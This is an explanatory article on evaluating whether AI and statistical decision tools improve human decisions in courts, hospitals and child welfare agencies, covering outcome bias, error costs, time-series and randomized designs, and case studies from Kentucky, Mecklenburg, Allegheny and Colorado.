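# Measuring whether AI improved high-stakes organizational decisions

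## What it means for a decision to get better

Courts, hospitals, child protection agencies and companies now give computer-generated advice to the people who make their most consequential decisions, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial, operate on a patient, investigate a family or hire an applicant. A person usually still decides, and the organization needs to know whether those decisions got better, which is harder to determine than whether the advice is accurate. Statisticians, economists and medical researchers have a few workable methods for this, all of which depend on distinctions that people often miss when they talk about "good decisions."

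Here, a *tool* is any system that gives a decision-maker a score, a recommendation or a comment. A large language model that comments on a doctor's notes is a tool, and so is a points table that a clerk could add up by hand. Much of the best evidence concerns simple statistical scores, not modern AI. In a review of AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that most risk instruments in use rest on old statistical techniques. They found only one working example of machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, a well-known score for American judges, adds up whole-number points for nine factors such as age and criminal history. Similarly, in medicine, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found 24 studies of decision support in routine primary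 care that met their criteria. In 14 of them, the tool was a fixed rule or equation that had not learned from data.

The methods for evaluating a points score also work for a language model, because a fair comparison doesn't depend on how the tool works. But the size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same, so a null result for a nine-factor score is weak grounds for predicting whether a current language model would improve or worsen the same judge's decisions.

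### A good decision can end badly

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If 70 is the figure for those who survive surgery, he would live another 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years on average with the operation and 10 without it. Since it would also relieve his pain, operating is the sound choice for most people in his position, even though some of them will die from it.

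Now suppose a different operation offers the same five extra years but kills 40% of patients, and the man has no pain to relieve. The average drops to 0.60 × 15 = 9 years, less than the 10 he would have without surgery, so recommending the operation is a mistake. Yet six in ten patients survive, gain five years, and have good reason to think well of the surgeon.

A single outcome is poor evidence about the quality of a single decision. The decision analyst Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called a decision a bet, whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on the result. Most people would agree with this in principle but fail to apply it. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical cases, some identical except for the outcome, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Although the students were told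 the odds in both versions, they rated the physician's decision to do the bypass 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

The earlier study had only twenty students, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Even among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count, or probably should not, ratings were higher after success (1.71 versus 0.96).

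After adopting a new AI tool, an organization risks misjudging the quality of its decisions if it reviews only the ones that turned out badly. Such a review includes decisions that were sound but unlucky and misses poor decisions that turned out well. The reviewers also know how each case ended, which they will find very hard to ignore.

Baron and Hershey recognize that outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a decision. When evaluators don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a clue that something was wrong. Evaluators can also estimate the odds from the results of many similar decisions. One death is almost no evidence of whether a surgeon is choosing the 8% operation or the 40% one, but the results of a hundred patients are enough to tell. *Decision quality* is therefore best understood as how often, and how badly, decision-makers are wrong across many decisions, given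 what they could have known at the time. Some risks are unforeseeable, so even perfect judgment leaves some errors, and a good tool can reduce the error rate toward that minimum but not below it.

### The counterfactual, and two ways to be wrong

Calling a decision wrong is a claim about something that did not happen. If a judge detains a man, the claim is about what he would have done if free. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same case under the other decision. Evaluating a tool involves a second counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same case without the tool. Nobody ever sees either one for an individual case. The decision also determines which outcomes can be observed, a problem called *selective labels*. A detained man, for example, has no chance to miss his court date. An organization can only compare a group of cases with similar cases that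 were handled the other way, and most of the work is making sure that the two groups really are similar.

With the counterfactual in hand, errors come in two kinds. A *false positive* is acting against a risk that would not have materialized, and a *false negative* is failing to act on one that did. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, apply this to bail. A judge who demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without it has made a false positive. A judge who releases someone whom the police then arrest for a new crime has made a false negative. They combine the two into one number:

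risk = (share of cases that are false negatives) + ℓ × (share of cases that are false positives)

Here ℓ is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, and the whole verdict on a tool can turn on it. Suppose that a tool makes an agency more cautious, with these invented results per 1,000 cases:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 100 | 80 |
| False positives | 150 | 190 |
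| Cost if both errors count the same (ℓ = 1) | 250 | 270 |
| Cost if a false positive counts a quarter as much (ℓ = 0.25) | 137.5 | 127.5 |

The tool prevented 20 false negatives and added 40 false positives. Keeping it makes sense only if a false positive is less than half as bad as a false negative, and more data cannot settle a disagreement about that.

The same ratio determines when to act on a single case. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows that a radiologist should act when the odds that the condition is present exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of one to four, or a 20% probability. A doctor who treats at 25% is then acting sensibly, even though most patients treated at that risk do not have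 the disease.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. They interpret some of the differences between strict and lenient judges this way, with strict judges accepting more needless detention in exchange for fewer crimes by people on release. An organization that doesn't state a ratio still applies one implicitly. Reporting plain accuracy, for example, amounts to ℓ = 1, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Few people would defend that for child abuse or cancer. Plain accuracy also misleads when the risk is uncommon. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that labels everyone safe is right 95% of the time.

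Ben-Michael and colleagues judge a decision only by what would have happened without the intervention, and they acknowledge this limitation. Detaining a man who would have reoffended counts as correct, whether or not detention did any good in the long run. Giving a drug to a patient who would have fallen ill counts as correct even if the drug doesn't work.

### From accurate advice to better outcomes

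An AI tool improves outcomes only if its output is accurate, people use it, their decisions change for the better, and the changed decisions make a difference to someone. Vendors usually have evidence that the output is accurate, but the tool can still fail at any of the later steps.

Jain and colleagues describe a skin cancer app that Swedish primary care doctors tried on real patients. The app separated melanomas from harmless lesions very well, with a 0.96 probability of scoring a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion (the area under the curve). But every lesion got the standard work-up regardless of its score, so the trial could not show whether the app would have changed anyone's care. An Australian test of glaucoma screening ran into trouble at an earlier step, because only 277 of 414 participants had retinal images that the software could analyze.

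For advice to improve a decision, people also have to look at it. Average uptake of computerized decision support was 34.2% in a 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, as quoted on the website Healthcare Economist. Only 12.4% of the otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake at all, so for most of this literature nobody can tell whether a tool was unhelpful or unused. Jain and colleagues reviewed a trial of a tool that showed physiotherapists how similar past patients had fared. The physiotherapists used it little, mostly to back up what they already did. Their patients were no more likely to report feeling better than patients in usual care (55.4% against 54.8%), and fewer of them made a meaningful gain in everyday function (59.7% against 70.3%).

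Using AI does not guarantee better decisions either. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an image classifier. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of them, yet access to it did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did use the predictions, since their own estimates moved toward them. Access improved diagnoses when the classifier was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The explanation that best fits the data is that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

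Organizations most often take for granted the last link, from better decisions to better outcomes. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials covering 1.2 million patients. The tools, mostly prompts and alerts inside electronic records, raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. Thirty trials also reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached their blood pressure target, and the median gain in those results was 0.3 percentage points. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of this kind is unsurprising. Suppose the recommended drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 10% to 8%. If another 5.8% of patients get it, the stroke rate in the whole group falls by 5.8% of 2 percentage points. That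 is about 0.12 points, or one fewer stroke for about every 860 patients. A hospital counting strokes would be unlikely to notice the difference, even though its decisions had improved.

Decision support sometimes does improve patients' outcomes. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) includes a study of 6,848 American pneumonia patients in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. Overall, the review found that tools built into the clinical workflow did better than passive alerts. But Jain and colleagues found only two primary care trials that measured outcomes patients would care about, and neither showed a benefit.

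### Person alone, person with tool, tool alone

"Does the AI help?" can mean several things. Comparing people working alone with similar people using the tool answers one question, and comparing the tool alone with either group answers another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the answers are logically separate. A score can predict well and still do no better than judges, or it can beat judges on its own and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

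The largest collection of such comparisons is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents carry out the analysis and keep it up to date. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the experimenters also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Part of that shortfall may be an artefact, because picking the higher of two noisy averages slightly overstates the winner's performance. The experiments also include creative tasks and measures of speed, which are very different from decisions such as those in bail hearings. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.

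The right comparison depends on what the organization could do. If the law requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is between the person with the tool and the person alone, which most directly measures whether decisions got better. The tool's performance alone becomes relevant when the organization could delegate decisions to it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly, most cases should go either to the radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. A study that only compared people with and without the tool would miss that possibility. Testing the tool alone is also insufficient, because people who receive its advice may decide no better than they did without it.

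### Why organizations find this hard to measure

Decisions are hard to evaluate partly because their outcomes are hard to measure. The consequences of leaving a child at home, or of hiring the wrong manager, can take years to appear. Serious harms are also rare enough that chance can hide an improvement. In a hospital unit that expects 50 deaths a year, the count typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so the effect of a tool that prevents five would be hard to detect in one year's figures. Records also don't always show what happened. Courts count rearrests, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes go unreported and that the number recorded varies with police resources. Most of the chest conditions that Agarwal and colleagues studied have no definitive test, so they had to use the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists as their standard.

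Organizations rarely change one thing at a time. A new tool tends to arrive with training, new staff or a new policy, and the cases shift from year to year. Jain and colleagues rated two studies at serious risk of bias because other things could have changed over the same period. In one, a Dutch study, treatment success for urinary infections rose from 75% to 80% after practices adopted a tool. In the other, three of four doctors in a screening program for diabetic eye disease changed their criteria, and the program had no comparison group over the same period.

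Staff opinions are the fastest evidence to collect and the least informative about decisions. In a trial of a tool for managing childhood asthma, 28 of 42 clinicians answered a survey. Their median estimates for reviewing a child's record were 3.5 minutes with the tool and 11.3 without it, but nobody timed the reviews. Asthma flare-ups occurred in 12% of children in the group supported by the tool and 15% of those in usual care, a gap that chance could easily produce among 184 children. The clinicians may well have been right about the time saved, but their estimates don't show whether the children got better care.

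## Baselines recorded before deployment, and before-and-after comparisons

Most organizations that adopt a tool have one comparison readily available, their own record from before adoption. Files kept for other purposes contain part of that record, such as whom a judge released or which patients returned to hospital. The rest exists only if someone collects it before the tool goes live, because afterward nobody can find out what staff would have decided without it.

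### What to record before the tool goes live

A *baseline* consists mainly of a series of real decisions that people made without the tool, each with a short reason written at the time. Reasons written later are poor evidence because knowing how a case ended changes how people judge the thinking behind it, as it did for the students Baron and Hershey studied. It also helps to record a probability. If a nurse writes "about 20%" beside certain patients' names, the hospital can later check whether about a fifth of them deteriorated and compare the nurse's estimates directly with the tool's. Having to give reasons may itself make people decide more carefully, so the organization should introduce the form for recording them some months before the tool and keep using it afterwards, to avoid crediting the tool with improvements the form caused.

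The baseline should also list the decision aids that people already use. Judges in Kentucky and in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had a risk score before the reforms that researchers studied, which limits what either study can show about the effect of introducing one.

The organization can count false positives and false negatives from these decisions, except where the decision itself kept the outcome from being observed (the selective labels problem). The observed outcomes can also be misleading. If the tool leads judges to release more people, the released group changes, and its failure rate can rise even if each extra release was reasonable.

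Disagreement between decision-makers can be used to estimate a minimum error rate without outcome data. Suppose two screeners separately read the same 200 files and reach opposite conclusions on 40 of them. One screener must be wrong on each of those 40 files, so together they made at least 40 errors in 400 decisions, or 10%. The true rate may be much higher because both can be wrong on the same file. This method works only if the screeners read identical files. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail while others released almost none, but the judges were not all seeing the same defendants.

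A change in the mix of cases can change the figures even when nobody's judgment has changed. Suppose a court releases 80% of low-risk defendants and 30% of high-risk ones. If 70% of its defendants are low-risk, it releases 65% overall. If that share drops to 50%, it releases 55%, and a tool introduced between the two periods appears to have made the judges stricter. Recalculating the later figure with the earlier mix brings it back to 65%, but the court can do this only if it knows the defendants' risk levels in both periods.

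Running the tool in *shadow mode*, on real cases but without showing its output to decision-makers, supplies those risk levels. It also identifies the cases where the tool's recommendation would have differed from the person's decision. Following the recommendations could change only those decisions, so their number limits how large the effect can be. Stevenson and Doleac calculated such a limit for Kentucky, where the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, used shadow-mode scores to find comparison patients in hospitals that did not yet have its alert.

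Researchers can sometimes compute the scores afterwards. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, rebuilt Kentucky's risk scores from court documents. This was possible because the score was a simple sum. It is much riskier with a tool that reads a whole medical record, because staff correct and add to the record after the decision. A score computed from the finished record therefore uses information that nobody had at the time. The vendor may also have replaced the model by then.

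The last thing to settle before deployment is the analysis, which includes the main outcome, the length of follow-up, the relative weight of the two kinds of error, the statistical model, and which months to leave out while staff learn the tool. An evaluator who looks at ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect" when the tool has none. Outcome definitions that sound equivalent can also give different results. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), the Mecklenburg study, measured new criminal charges while a defendant's case was open. But the time that courts took to close cases changed after the reform, and a longer wait gives a defendant more time to be charged again. The study therefore also counted new charges within one year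 of arrest, a period that was the same length before and after the reform.

### The interrupted time series

The crudest comparison sets the average before the tool against the average after it. An *interrupted time series* improves on this by using the earlier months to estimate where things were heading, and then measuring how far the later months departed from that course. The usual model is:

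Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome in month t, such as the percentage of decisions that were wrong. T is the month in which the tool goes live, and Dₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. Read aloud, the terms are:

- β₀, the level: where the error rate stood when the record began.
- β₁, the trend: how much it was already changing each month before the tool.
- β₂, the change in level: how far it jumped when the tool went live.
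- β₃, the change in trend: how much its monthly change differed from then on.
- εₜ: whatever else happened to push that month up or down.

The estimated effect k months after the start is β₂ + β₃k, so it can grow or shrink with time.

An invented agency's error rate starts at 20% and falls by 0.1 points a month for two years, reaching 17.6%. When the agency deploys the tool, the rate drops by 2 points to 15.6% and then stays flat for a year. In the model, β₂ is −2 and β₃ is +0.1, because the old monthly improvement has stopped. The simple before-and-after difference in averages is 18.8% minus 15.6%, or 3.2 points. But the old trend alone would have brought the average for that year down to 17.0%, so the tool accounts for only 1.4 points. If the rate stays flat, the gain is gone after 20 months, when the old trend would have reached 15.6% on its own.

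Redcross and colleagues used a version of this, fitting the trend only to the months before the reform, projecting it forward, and measuring the difference between the projection and what happened. Because the uncertainty bands widen as the projection gets further from the reform, they concentrated on cases from the sixth month. Neighboring months also tend to resemble each other, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

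### What defeats it

Comparing outcomes with a projection of the old trend assumes that the trend would have continued without the tool. Trends can change for other reasons, and a falling percentage must eventually level off. In Mecklenburg, cases took an average of 12 days longer to close than projected for people arrested in the reform's sixth month, and 38 days less for those arrested in its eighteenth. It is hard to attribute both differences to a single reform, although the researchers suggest that prosecutors may have adapted.

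When the outcome jumps, the model also cannot separate the effect of a new score from the effect of the training that came with it. *Synthetic Control Analysis of the Short-Term Impact* (2021), a study of crime in New York City after New York State abolished money bail for many charges, uses an interrupted time series only as a starting point. To separate the reform's effect from the effects of other events at the time, it relies on comparisons with places that had not changed their bail laws.

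A change in who arrives, as in the release-rate example, or in what people write down can produce the same pattern. A tool that needs complete data may prompt staff to record falls or infections they used to leave out, making harm seem to rise. In Mecklenburg, court staff kept updating the records on how cases ended, so the outcomes of the newest cases were the least certain.

Regression to the mean is the error that most exaggerates a tool's benefit. Suppose a hospital unit expects 50 deaths a year and has 62, largely through bad luck. Its managers are now more likely than usual to buy a new tool. The following year the unit will probably be back near 50 deaths, a fall of about 19%, even if the tool has no effect. Using only the bad year as the baseline would therefore make almost any tool look effective. A longer baseline helps because it shows that the year was unusual.

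### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky's pretrial officers had used some form of risk score since the 1970s, though not consistently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges still made the final decision.

The size of the effect depends on which outcome is measured. According to The Intercept (2020), reporting a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. But Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. The two figures may cover somewhat different groups, but many of the people newly released without bail might otherwise have paid it, which would also produce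 such a gap. The median judge overrode the tool's default recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Stevenson and Doleac found just as little change after Virginia adopted a score for sentencing.

The small gain did not last. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law, and by early 2016 more than half of the rise in release without bail had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways." That is the most likely explanation, given how many recommendations judges overrode, but data from one state cannot prove it. Five years after the law, a change in the kinds of people police arrested could have caused some of the decline. An evaluation that stopped at six months would have missed it.

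Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law gave judges no lenient recommendation. Relative to the high-risk group, decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright also checked whether judges had been using the risk levels before the law. Defendants just below and just above the line between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so any jump in bail decisions at that line should come from judges looking at the risk level. Comparing the jump before the law with the jump after it, Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases, which suggests that the law did more than give judges a score.

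Most of the change therefore came from the recommendation. After adjusting for judges who had ignored the scores before, Albright estimates that it increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanor charges, although any judge could already see that they were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that some of the blame for a bad outcome shifts from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation. An evaluator who assumed the law only gave judges a prediction would have attributed the effect to better information, when it came largely from a change in incentives.

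### Mecklenburg County's change of score

Mecklenburg County, which includes the city of Charlotte, had used a Virginia risk score since 2011 and switched to the Public Safety Assessment in June 2014. The county also trained its court staff and encouraged a presumption that people should go free before trial without paying. Redcross and colleagues analyzed 93,950 cases and compared what happened with the trend from the 29 months before the switch. These are their results for people arrested in December 2014:

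| Outcome | Projected from earlier trend | Observed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bail as the final release condition | 51.1% | 40.4% | −10.7 |
| Still detained after the magistrate's hearing | 72.8% | 57.3% | −15.5 |
| Money bail at the judge's first hearing, domestic violence cases only | 54.0% | 51.2% | −2.8 |
| Missed at least one court date | 18.5% | 19.2% | +0.7 |
| New charge while the case was open | 25.3% | 27.7% | +2.4 |

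The second row shows why the first row alone is not good evidence that the new score worked. Magistrates decide soon after arrest, before anyone has calculated the score, so they could not have been responding to it. By the time of the judge's hearing, where the score was available, magistrates had already released many of the easier cases, so the judges were facing a different group of people from before.

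The researchers avoided this problem by looking at domestic violence cases, which by law had to wait for a judge. In those cases, the use of money bail stayed close to its earlier downward trend. Domestic violence cases are unusual, so this is weak evidence about other cases, but it fits the view that training and a shift in culture caused most of the change.

The county could reasonably conclude that it had released more people without a large visible drop in court attendance. The evidence on crime is less reassuring than the study's summary of "no evidence" of an effect. New charges were somewhat above the projection on every measure, including felonies within a year of arrest (18.5% against a projected 16.6%). A larger share of defendants faced felony charges after the switch, which could explain the difference. The researchers did not report statistical significance because the earlier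 figures varied so much.

In a supplementary report, Redcross and colleagues state that a county that swaps one score for another provides no evidence about introducing a score where there was none. They also found that judges' decisions matched the new recommendations in 61% of cases. This doesn't show that the recommendations influenced judges, who might have made many of the same decisions without them. The figure means little unless we also know how often judges' earlier, unaided decisions would have matched the recommendations.

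### Allegheny County's child welfare score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, planned the evaluation before it had the tool, which few organizations do. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page dates the start of formal evaluation to 2015, and the tool went live in August 2016. It gives hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible neglect or similar risk, to help them decide whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or close the report ("screening out"). The tool doesn't cover reports of abuse in the stricter legal sense, because the county has to investigate all of them.

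Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children from the 19 months before the tool with about 34,000 from the 18 months after full implementation. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. Accuracy rose for the investigated children and may have slipped slightly for the others. The share of children whom staff chose to investigate stopped falling.

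The tool may not have caused this, because the county changed its rules on home visits at the same time, ending the automatic visit for households whose youngest child was between 4 and 6. Most of the slight loss of accuracy was among children of those ages, so the new visiting rule is at least as likely a cause as the score. The measures also capture what the county cares about only indirectly, since "further action" is the agency's own decision and a new report depends on somebody noticing and calling. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince checked whether 11 call screeners had become more consistent with one another. They found no significant change, but said that they probably had too few cases to detect one in some of the comparisons.

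In Allegheny, the gain in accuracy partly faded, as it had in Kentucky, and it faded faster for Black children than for white children. In a large county in the western United States, a software quirk let staff see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found that access to the score led staff to investigate fewer low-risk reports, mainly in the early months. This is better evidence of fading than Allegheny's, because any general drift in practice would also have affected the afternoon meetings.

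Allegheny had updated its score by the time of the second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince followed children for 180 days instead of 60 and included removals from home. But they compared October 2019 to March 2021 with the same pre-tool period, which had ended more than three years earlier, and 13 of the 17 later months fell in or after March 2020, when the pandemic began to disrupt schools and services. They state that they could not fully separate the effects of the score from those of the policies around it, or tell what would have happened without COVID-19.

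Some results are also hard to classify as good or bad. Among children whom staff had investigated, the chance that a later report would lead to another investigation rose by 3.8 percentage points. The evaluators had counted this as a sign of accuracy, reasoning that staff had identified the children who really were at risk. It could equally mean that the first investigation had not solved the problem. Staff who took the later report also saw the score, so a child with a high score was likely to be screened in twice whether or not the score was right.

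Staff had no score for abuse reports, so the evaluators could use those reports as a partial check. Removals from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 points among investigated children whose reports had gone through the tool, and by 1.5 points among children in abuse reports. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves about 1.2 points that the tool might account for. This estimate is valid only if the pandemic and the new policies affected both groups of families equally, which is doubtful because abuse allegations are more urgent and often involve the police.

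## Randomizing access to the tool

Randomization solves the problem that Allegheny County's evaluators faced when the pandemic coincided with their later period. If a lottery determines which families' scores the staff can see, a pandemic or a new visiting policy affects both groups of families alike. Any difference in their outcomes then comes from staff seeing the scores or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

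### What the lottery assigns

An experiment can test an algorithm without letting it make decisions, and in most public agencies the law would forbid letting it decide. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool scores a family on its past contact with the agency and ignores the new allegation. But state law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and therefore a low score. The agency also has no legal basis to investigate a family with a long history and a high score if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. If the algorithm had decided the cases of one group of families, the county would have broken the law by skipping required investigations and by opening others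 without a legal basis.

Randomizing *access* to the score avoids this. The workers keep full authority over every case, and they could already look up nearly all the information behind the score. Families in the comparison group get the same process as before. Accurate advice often fails to improve decisions, so nobody knows at the start of a trial whether the tool works. If they did, withholding it by lottery would be hard to defend. The county made the score available for all families when the trial ended.

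A trial like this measures the *effect of access*, which is the average outcome of all cases where the tool was available, whether or not anyone looked at it, minus the average outcome of all cases where it was not. Comparing cases where staff used the tool with cases where they didn't can badly mislead. Suppose a tool has no effect, and staff open it only for the hardest 40% of cases. They are wrong in 30% of those cases and 10% of the rest, so the tool appears to triple the error rate. In a randomized trial, both groups would have an error rate of 18%, which correctly shows no effect.

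The *effect of use* can be recovered from the same trial:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share of cases with use when the tool is available − share with use when it is not)

If the tool cuts errors in the hard cases from 30% to 25%, the error rate of the whole group falls from 18% to 16%. Dividing those 2 points by 0.4, the share of cases in which staff opened the tool, gives the 5-point improvement in those cases. The formula works only if access affects errors solely through use of the tool, which would be false if, for example, staff in the access group also received extra training. An organization deciding whether to adopt an optional tool usually needs the 2-point figure, since it can't assume that its staff will always open the tool.

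### Choosing the unit

The lottery can assign access by case, household, decision-maker, site, or team and day. The choice matters because the groups can influence each other (*contamination*), which can make the tool's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

A trial underestimates a tool's benefit when workers apply what they learn from it to the comparison group. A worker who sees scores for half of the cases may start to notice the same warning signs in the other half, so the comparison group improves too. Displacement makes the tool look more useful than it is. If an agency can make only 30 visits a week, and the score moves one visit from a family in the comparison group to an equally needy family in the access group, the access group does better and the comparison group does worse. The trial then records a benefit, although the agency has done no more good than before.

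Assigning larger units reduces some of this contamination, but it costs sample size. Cases in the same *cluster*, a group that gets or doesn't get the tool as a whole, tend to resemble one another, so each additional case adds less information. The number of cases needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if two cases in the same cluster are no more alike than any other two cases, and 1 if they are identical. In the table, the household figures are the ones Grimon and Mills assumed and the others are invented.

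| Unit | How the groups can affect each other | Cases per unit (m) | ρ | Cases needed, relative to randomizing unrelated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | The same person decides with and without the tool, and siblings or repeat cases can land in different groups | 1 | – | 1.0 |
| Household | The same workers handle both groups | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Team and day | Workers change teams, and families return on other days | 5 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
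| Decision-maker | Colleagues talk and pass cases to each other | 100 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| Site | Few routes, mainly staff who move between sites | 1,000 | 0.02 | 21.0 |

Collecting more cases per site soon adds little information. With ten hospitals and a ρ of 0.02, the trial can never provide more information than 500 unrelated patients would, however many patients each hospital treats. Exceeding that limit requires more hospitals. With few clusters, the better hospitals or doctors can also easily end up in the same group by chance.

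Randomizing decision-makers rather than cases prevents a person's experience with the tool from affecting their own decisions in the comparison cases. This is impossible with only one decision-maker, as in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases.

### The Colorado trial

In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, about six social workers meet each weekday morning to go through new reports. A worker reads out the allegation, the team checks the family's history, and all of them must agree on whether to send an investigator. About 170 workers took part over 17 months from November 2020. After the team heard an allegation, one member looked the report up in the tool. If the family was in the access group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score displayed most prominently. Otherwise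 it showed no score. The score represents the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years, which is under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20.

Software randomly assigned each household the first time someone reported it, and the household was meant to keep that assignment if reported again. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,810 family groups. Workers wrote down the score in 73% of cases where they could see one, and probably looked at it in some others without writing it down.

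The trial is unusual because Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with records of emergency and inpatient visits from hospitals across the state. Agencies typically judge their decisions by their own records, as in Allegheny County, and those records are more likely to show a confirmed injury if an investigator has visited the child. Hospital staff had no reason to know which group a child was in, and statewide records also cover families that move to another county. The researchers left out the first 30 days after the report, when an investigator might send a child to a doctor for an old problem.

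They counted six kinds of hospital visit that previous research had linked to maltreatment. To combine them into a single *harm index*, they subtracted the comparison group's average from each count, divided by its standard deviation, averaged the six results and standardized that average in the same way. The index gives each kind of visit equal weight, so one extra visit of a rare kind raises it much more than one of a common kind.

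| Outcome | Comparison group, visits per child | Change with access | Change in % | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −0.069 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −0.034 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −0.016 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −0.005 | −34% | 0.14 |
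| Maltreatment diagnosed by a doctor | 0.012 | −0.002 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | – | 0.046 |

The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 higher than the others, so the effect is about a tenth of that gap. Dividing the drop by the 73% rate of recorded use gives an effect of 0.069 for using the tool. That figure is probably too high, because some workers must have read the score without recording it. If 90% actually used it, the effect is about 0.056.

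Workers investigated about 30% of reports in both groups. When the number of investigations is fixed, moving one from a child who didn't need it to a child who did removes both a false positive and a false negative. So if the trial's result is right, decisions improved regardless of how a county weighs a needless investigation against a missed case of abuse.

Teams with scores did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without scores did. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let teams spend less effort on family history and give more attention to the new allegation. Teams with scores were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words like "new" and "prior." They also seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators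 found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% for teams without scores. The children whom teams with scores chose not to investigate later had a somewhat lower harm index than those whom teams without scores turned away. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any number might have been enough to remind workers of the family's history.

### How far to trust the result

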